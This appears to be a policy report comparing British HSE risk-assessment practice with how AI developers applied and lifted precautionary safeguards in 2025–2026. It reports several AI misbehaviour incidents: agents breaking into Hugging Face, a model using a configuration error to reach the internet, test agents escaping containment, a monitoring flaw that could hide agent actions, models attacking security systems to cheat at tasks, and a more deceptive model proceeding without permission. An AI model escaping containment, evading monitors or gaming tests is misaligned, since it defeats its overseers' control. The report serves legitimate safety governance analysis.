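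A regulator usually needs a rough estimate of the number of deaths as well, because a weapon that could kill ten people calls for different controls from one that could kill a million. Koessler and colleagues also describe scales with bands, such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, and the assessor has to defend only the choice of band. The band should not extend beyond the harm whose causes experts can explain. If they can explain how an attack on a power company would cut power to a city for a week, but not to the whole country, the scenario should be the week-long outage in the city.

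This limit can exclude most of the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks that a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100 million. The first contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second 10. Leaving out the second because it is so unlikely would omit 99% of the expected deaths from the assessment. If there is a reasoned causal account of how the second attack could happen, it belongs in the assessment as a separate scenario. If there isn't, the assessor should list it among the exclusions so that others can challenge the decision.

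### Recording what the scenario leaves out

OpenAI's study excluded a third kind of dangerous capability that the company tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems. Wallace and colleagues did not try to maximise this ability, explaining that gpt-oss was not close to the high level and that a little additional training was unlikely to increase it much. Because the study states both reasons, outsiders can dispute them.

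A complete record would also list the evidence that would reverse the exclusion. For gpt-oss, that evidence might be a test in which a version with better tools completes a research task that normally takes an AI engineer several days.

Feakins and colleagues describe a failure called "paper safety", in which a safety document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A list of exclusions can fail this way if the developer writes it after choosing a release date. The assessor should therefore write down the hazard, the users and the planned exclusions before seeing the test results, and give reasons for any later change.

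### A trial with novices in a laboratory

One part of the biological scenario has unusually good evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus, using harmless materials. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that detect dangerous requests. The trial therefore excluded the effect of safeguards, as the first version of a worst-case scenario should.

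The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI help (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

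An assessor might be tempted to multiply this figure by itself once for each task:

| Effect on each task | Effect over three tasks | Effect over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0.4 times | 0.2 times |
| 1.42 times | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 2.62 times | 18 times | 123 times |

Over five tasks, the highest result is more than 500 times the lowest. The table shows how much a modest doubt about each step can change the result for a long scenario, but it is not a forecast, because the calculation contains several mistakes.

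A probability cannot exceed 100%. In the internet group, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, and 18 times that is nearly 120%. The highest figure can be impossible even for a single task. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have multiplied that success rate by more than about 1.8.

The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, although someone who is careful and patient will probably do better at all of them. When planning the trial, the researchers allowed for this by assuming a moderate correlation between two of the three core tasks. They expected 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the internet group to succeed at the individual tasks, and 18.8% to complete all three. If the tasks were independent, 13% would complete all three. The same planning figures imply that AI would multiply the share completing all three by about 2.4 if the tasks were independent,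 but by about 2.1 with the assumed correlation.

Finally, AI may not help equally with every task. The participants found it useful for step-by-step instructions, but it often gave them wrong answers when a task required detailed analysis of genetic sequences. Using the highest figure for every task also compounds the caution, as multiplying the safety factors for the solvent does.

Hong and colleagues avoided these problems by directly estimating AI's effect on success in the whole three-task sequence. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The upper end is far below the factor of 18 that compounding gives. Applying that upper end to the internet group's 6.6% success rate suggests that at most about 15% of such novices would complete the sequence with AI help.

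This 15% is a reasonable worst case for the people and models in the trial. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. They greatly underestimated how hard the tasks were. But their figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial's results do not rule out.

### From the trial to a scenario

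Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models they tested are more than a year old, and developers have since released stronger ones. The participants also differed from the hypothetical novice in ways that probably reduced their chances of success. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four 40-hour weeks, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

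Other differences make the real task harder than the trial. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some tasks. A real attacker would have to manage without this help, combine the results into a finished product, which the trial did not require, and avoid being caught. The 15% is therefore an estimate for one stage of the scenario, and the assessor needs separate evidence for the others.

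For a current model, the assessor could start with the 15% and adjust it openly. If a new model scored much higher than the 2025 models on tests of laboratory problem-solving, the assessor might assume that 30% of novices would complete the sequence, and name a new trial as the evidence that would change this figure. The assessor would have to judge the size of the adjustment. In the 2025 trial, very good scores on written tests did not lead to a large improvement in the laboratory, so doubling the figure would be cautious, but still far more realistic than multiplying it by 123.

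The assessor also has to consider how many people would try. AI could encourage more people to begin, and in the trial a larger share of the AI group started the tasks. If AI help doubled both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, the number of successes would quadruple. A trial that recruits and pays its participants cannot measure how many people would try on their own.

The scientist in the table of users needs a separate scenario. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so a model might help them more than it helps novices. If so, a developer that tested only novices would have chosen the wrong hypothetical person.

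### If extinction is always the worst case

The procedure would be useless if it led to the same conclusion for every model. An imaginative person can extend almost any scenario until everyone dies, and a regulator that accepted all such scenarios would have to treat a spelling checker like the most capable AI system.

HSE avoids this by requiring each scenario to be credible. For AI, this means each step in a scenario must depend on something the particular model can do. For example, a scenario in which a model copies itself to other computers and resists removal is not credible if the model fails simple tests of operating a computer. The assessor should reject an extinction scenario that would apply equally well to any model, because it contains no information about the one being assessed.

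This reply is weaker for the most capable models. When testers can no longer find tasks that a model fails, they lose their best reason for ruling out extreme scenarios, and several frontier models might then have the same worst case. This could be correct, just as two identical chlorine tanks beside the same town have the same worst case. The developers could still need different controls, depending on who can use each model, which systems it can access and how quickly they can shut it down.

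Since HSE assumes a worse case when uncertainty is greater, a developer that has barely tested its model should have to plan for a worse case than one that has thoroughly tested a similar model.

### If the severity has no limit

Extinction also causes trouble for the ALARP comparison, because nobody can put a reliable value on the risk.

Some decisions do not require a value for the severity. Suppose one measure costs £2 million and removes 30% of the chance of a catastrophe, while another costs £20 million and removes 40%. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and harm *S*, the benefits are 0.3*pS* and 0.4*pS*, so the first measure removes 7.5 times as much risk per pound for any finite values of *p* and *S*. The developer should start with the first measure. But this method only ranks the measures, so the developer would still need a value for *pS* to decide whether to pay for the second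 one as well.

Some risks are also intolerable whatever a comparison of costs and benefits shows. In paragraph 120 of R2P2, HSE says that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

Taken literally, this would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of causing a catastrophe. Requiring a good reason to expect harm removes the most speculative cases, but some will remain. If there is a credible way for a model to cause human extinction, somebody has to decide whether any remaining probability of that is tolerable. That decision is political, like the one ministers made about Canvey Island, and neither the assessor nor the developer has the authority to make it.

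The assessor can still make that decision easier by keeping the scenarios separate. For an attack that might kill up to 100,000 people, the ALARP comparison works as well as it does for other uncertain hazards, and the developer can use it to choose safeguards. The assessor sends any scenario above that level to whoever has the authority to refuse the model, along with its causal steps, the evidence for each step and a list of measures that would interrupt it. The developer should not average the two kinds of scenario into one figure, because a small change in the guessed probability of extinction would then affect the figure more than everything the developer had learned about the smaller attacks.

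## Precautionary safeguards at AI developers and how they are lifted

AI developers have already had to decide how to handle models when they could not tell how dangerous the models were. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times applied strict safeguards to a model before they knew whether it needed them, and in 2026 both companies stopped some of their training. Both companies wrote the rules they followed, so they also decided what evidence was enough to relax a safeguard or restart a training run.

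### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated attackers. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

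The policy required ASL-3 for models that had crossed the threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. As with gross disproportion, whoever wanted to do less had the burden of proof, and Anthropic could not meet it for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Whether the precaution applied depended on evidence about the particular model. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, did not come close to the threshold.

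The main new control was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block harmful ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found general ways around the classifiers. It limited how fast data could leave its systems, because stealing the model would require copying a very large file.

Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it "may remove or adjust" the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It did not say what test result would lead to that conclusion, when it would decide or who outside the company would check. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found no clear benefit from AI for novices. Such evidence might have prompted a review, but nobody could say whether it met Anthropic's condition.

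Anthropic also acted early to practise using the safeguards before it needed them. That reason would still apply if Opus 4 were found not to need them, since the next model would probably be more capable. BSE was declining when Britain relaxed its controls, whereas AI developers keep releasing more capable models. A developer may have stopped selling a model by the time it finds that the model does not need the safeguards.

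### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI rates its models under its *Preparedness Framework*, in which two levels, "High" and "Critical", call for stronger safeguards. The ratings concern severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. HSE's criterion for a single accident starts at 50 deaths. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but those harms do not determine the ratings.

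In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI set out plans for more testing, outside advice and tighter security. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, as High in biology, without definitive evidence that it could give a novice meaningful help. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cyber security with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and each rating triggered the safeguards that its framework requires at that level.

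OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then, and by August 2026 it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in the ordinary way. If the February rating was too cautious, the mistake lasted only a few months before a more capable model justified the same safeguards.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

A model is Critical in cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

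OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also delayed the model's release. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

Further tests settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

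OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after 25 days of doubt. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation before acting, its staff would have spent those 25 days working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

OpenAI released Astra despite this finding, judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to follow this with a programme for defenders. For everyone else, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used known tricks for getting round refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's higher refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). OpenAI therefore relied heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring that backed up the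 refusals.

OpenAI set no date for widening access. It said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is a reason to relax them based on the burden on users, and a regulator would want OpenAI to keep that reason separate from any claim that the danger had fallen.

### What OpenAI offered as evidence for restarting

OpenAI gave its most specific evidence for its smallest restart, which restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks. It had suspended access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the new tests and monitoring that followed. Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and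 staff judged all the missed ones to be minor. Replaying these cases was a fair test of whether OpenAI had fixed the failures it knew about, but it could not reveal another unanticipated failure like the original one.

OpenAI's pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July was much larger. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that before proceeding, the company wanted evidence from smaller runs and tests about how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the models were aligned (acted as their developers intended). It does not say how good the results had to be.

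Ten days later OpenAI restarted the run, explaining that the new safety and security requirements were in place. That showed the safeguards existed, but not that they worked. OpenAI did publish one encouraging result at about the same time. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

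How much this establishes depends on the number of tests, since 100 clean tests would support only a claim that the true rate is below about 3%. The result also concerns Astra, while the run OpenAI had held back was for future versions of it, and a clean result for one version is poor evidence about the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that one such version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release in late September.

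On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its network controls so that no single compromise would be enough to allow such access. It paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in Teknisk Ukeblad. Outsiders cannot check whether this condition is met, because it depends on the company's own confidence.

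OpenAI tested its safeguards more severely this time by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed by its monitors.

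This is better evidence than OpenAI gave in August because the test could have gone badly, and at first did. But repairing the flaws that testers found does not show that few remain. It would help to know how many new flaws testers found in the last round of attacks, because a number close to zero would be a much better reason to restart than a long list of repairs.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a separate pilot review the day before. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards,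 but they had not verified this.

### Pauses at Anthropic

In the summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike its previous delay, this one did not follow an incident. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training and gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its next generation of models to meet a higher standard of safety and alignment than it had achieved so far. It moved dozens of engineers to this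 work and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security progress was unsatisfactory in January. Smaller research runs continued.

### The cases against the British procedure

The table compares four of these decisions with the six steps for relaxing a control that British practice suggests.

| Step | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | OpenAI's restart, 28 August 2026 | OpenAI's restart, 1 October 2026 | Anthropic's delay, November 2026 |
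|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumption | Yes: the model might help novices make weapons | Yes: training might be unsafe without stronger safeguards | Yes: agents might escape again | Yes: safeguards are too weak for the next model |
| Named evidence | Partly: more tests, but no pass mark | Partly: smaller runs and tests, but no pass mark | Mostly afterwards: attempted escapes | Partly: progress on security, but no pass mark |
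| Responsible party | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Review date | None | None | None | January 2027 |
| Stepwise relaxation | Partly: exemptions for vetted users | Partly: smaller work first, but some small runs still on hold | Yes: training resumed without internet access | Not yet applicable |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet applicable |

The missing pass marks matter most when a company loses money every day it waits. In September, OpenAI could have announced that it would restart after, say, ten consecutive days of attacks by its strongest agents without an escape. It might still have restarted on the same date in October, but nobody would have had to wonder whether it had chosen the standard to fit the results.

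OpenAI has developed monitoring further than the other steps. In August it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work, so an agent could keep going for an hour after detection. By November OpenAI had built a system called Control Room, which stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that an automated monitor can itself order the stop, and that all requests to the models stop if Control Room fails. OpenAI also said that a monitor had detected the September incident, in which containment failed.

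OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. Few developers have published such a figure, which anyone applying the ALARP test to a training run would need.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

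These safety cases would come well before release, while developers can still change the model. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that developers concentrate on the moment of release. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model.

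Under the guidelines, developers should take some demanding technical measures, which include attacking their own containment with partly trained versions of the model, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. The last measure is directly relevant to results like Astra's clean score, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

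According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

Giving several reviewers a veto protects best when they think independently. If each of three independent reviewers has a 70% chance of noticing a serious fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 97%. If the reviewers all rely on the same test results and face the same release date, that chance may be little better than 70%. HSE deals with this by having someone outside the company challenge the safety case.

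OpenAI has begun to arrange outside review. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to try to refute. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

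By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. With so many tasks to approve, the greatest danger is the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues describe.

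### Whether developers should be able to rewrite their rules

Developers argue that they need flexible rules because they are still learning which safeguards work. Anthropic expected its first ASL-3 safeguards to be imperfect and wanted to improve them quickly. If a law had fixed the design of its classifiers in May 2025, Anthropic might have had to keep using a poor design.

Developers can also cite competition as a reason to relax safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them. Axios reported that the company withdrew this commitment when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic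 argued that if one developer stopped to make its models safe while others carried on, the least careful companies could end up setting the pace.

This could well be true, and a government deciding whether to restrict one company would have to consider it. It is a much weaker reason for a company to excuse itself. Under HSE's rules, a firm has to control its own risks, while government considers effects elsewhere, such as rail passengers switching to cars. Every developer that is not clearly ahead can also make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses.

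Later events support the developers to some extent. OpenAI paused twice at considerable cost. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model, only days after listing its shares, when new investors might have preferred speed. These pauses show that a company may stop without a binding promise, but not what it would do if it were behind its rivals, a situation the old pledge covered and the new policy does not.

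The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already criticised changes to Anthropic's commitments around the time of the ASL-3 release. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had avoided technically breaking a commitment by treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3 without finding that it had. This is a weakness of precautionary ratings. Without a review date, a developer can apply the safeguards, leave the finding open and indefinitely put off any duties that begin only when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold.

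OpenAI's commitments have also shifted. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements but argued that they fell short of that promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company will update the document as the company's processes and legal requirements change.

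It can be reasonable to revise a rule, and HSE revised R2P2 after consulting on a draft. But in established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria before judging the risk against them. A developer that can change the criteria after seeing the results can pass any test. To avoid this, it could apply tighter rules at once but looser rules only to models it has not yet begun to train, and publish its reasons for loosening a rule before the change takes effect. This would still leave it most of the flexibility it wants.

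### The position in December 2026

OpenAI is training its frontier models again, without live internet access. On 2 December it announced an agreement to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses, citing improvements to its safeguards and stronger contractual protections over how customers use the models (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Anthropic's pretraining remains on hold until at least January.

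Both companies now want rules that bind their competitors too. Amodei has proposed a federal law under which developers would assess risks before each new training run, independent bodies would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

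OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because it calculated them with internal code. It has not said who would enforce the limits.
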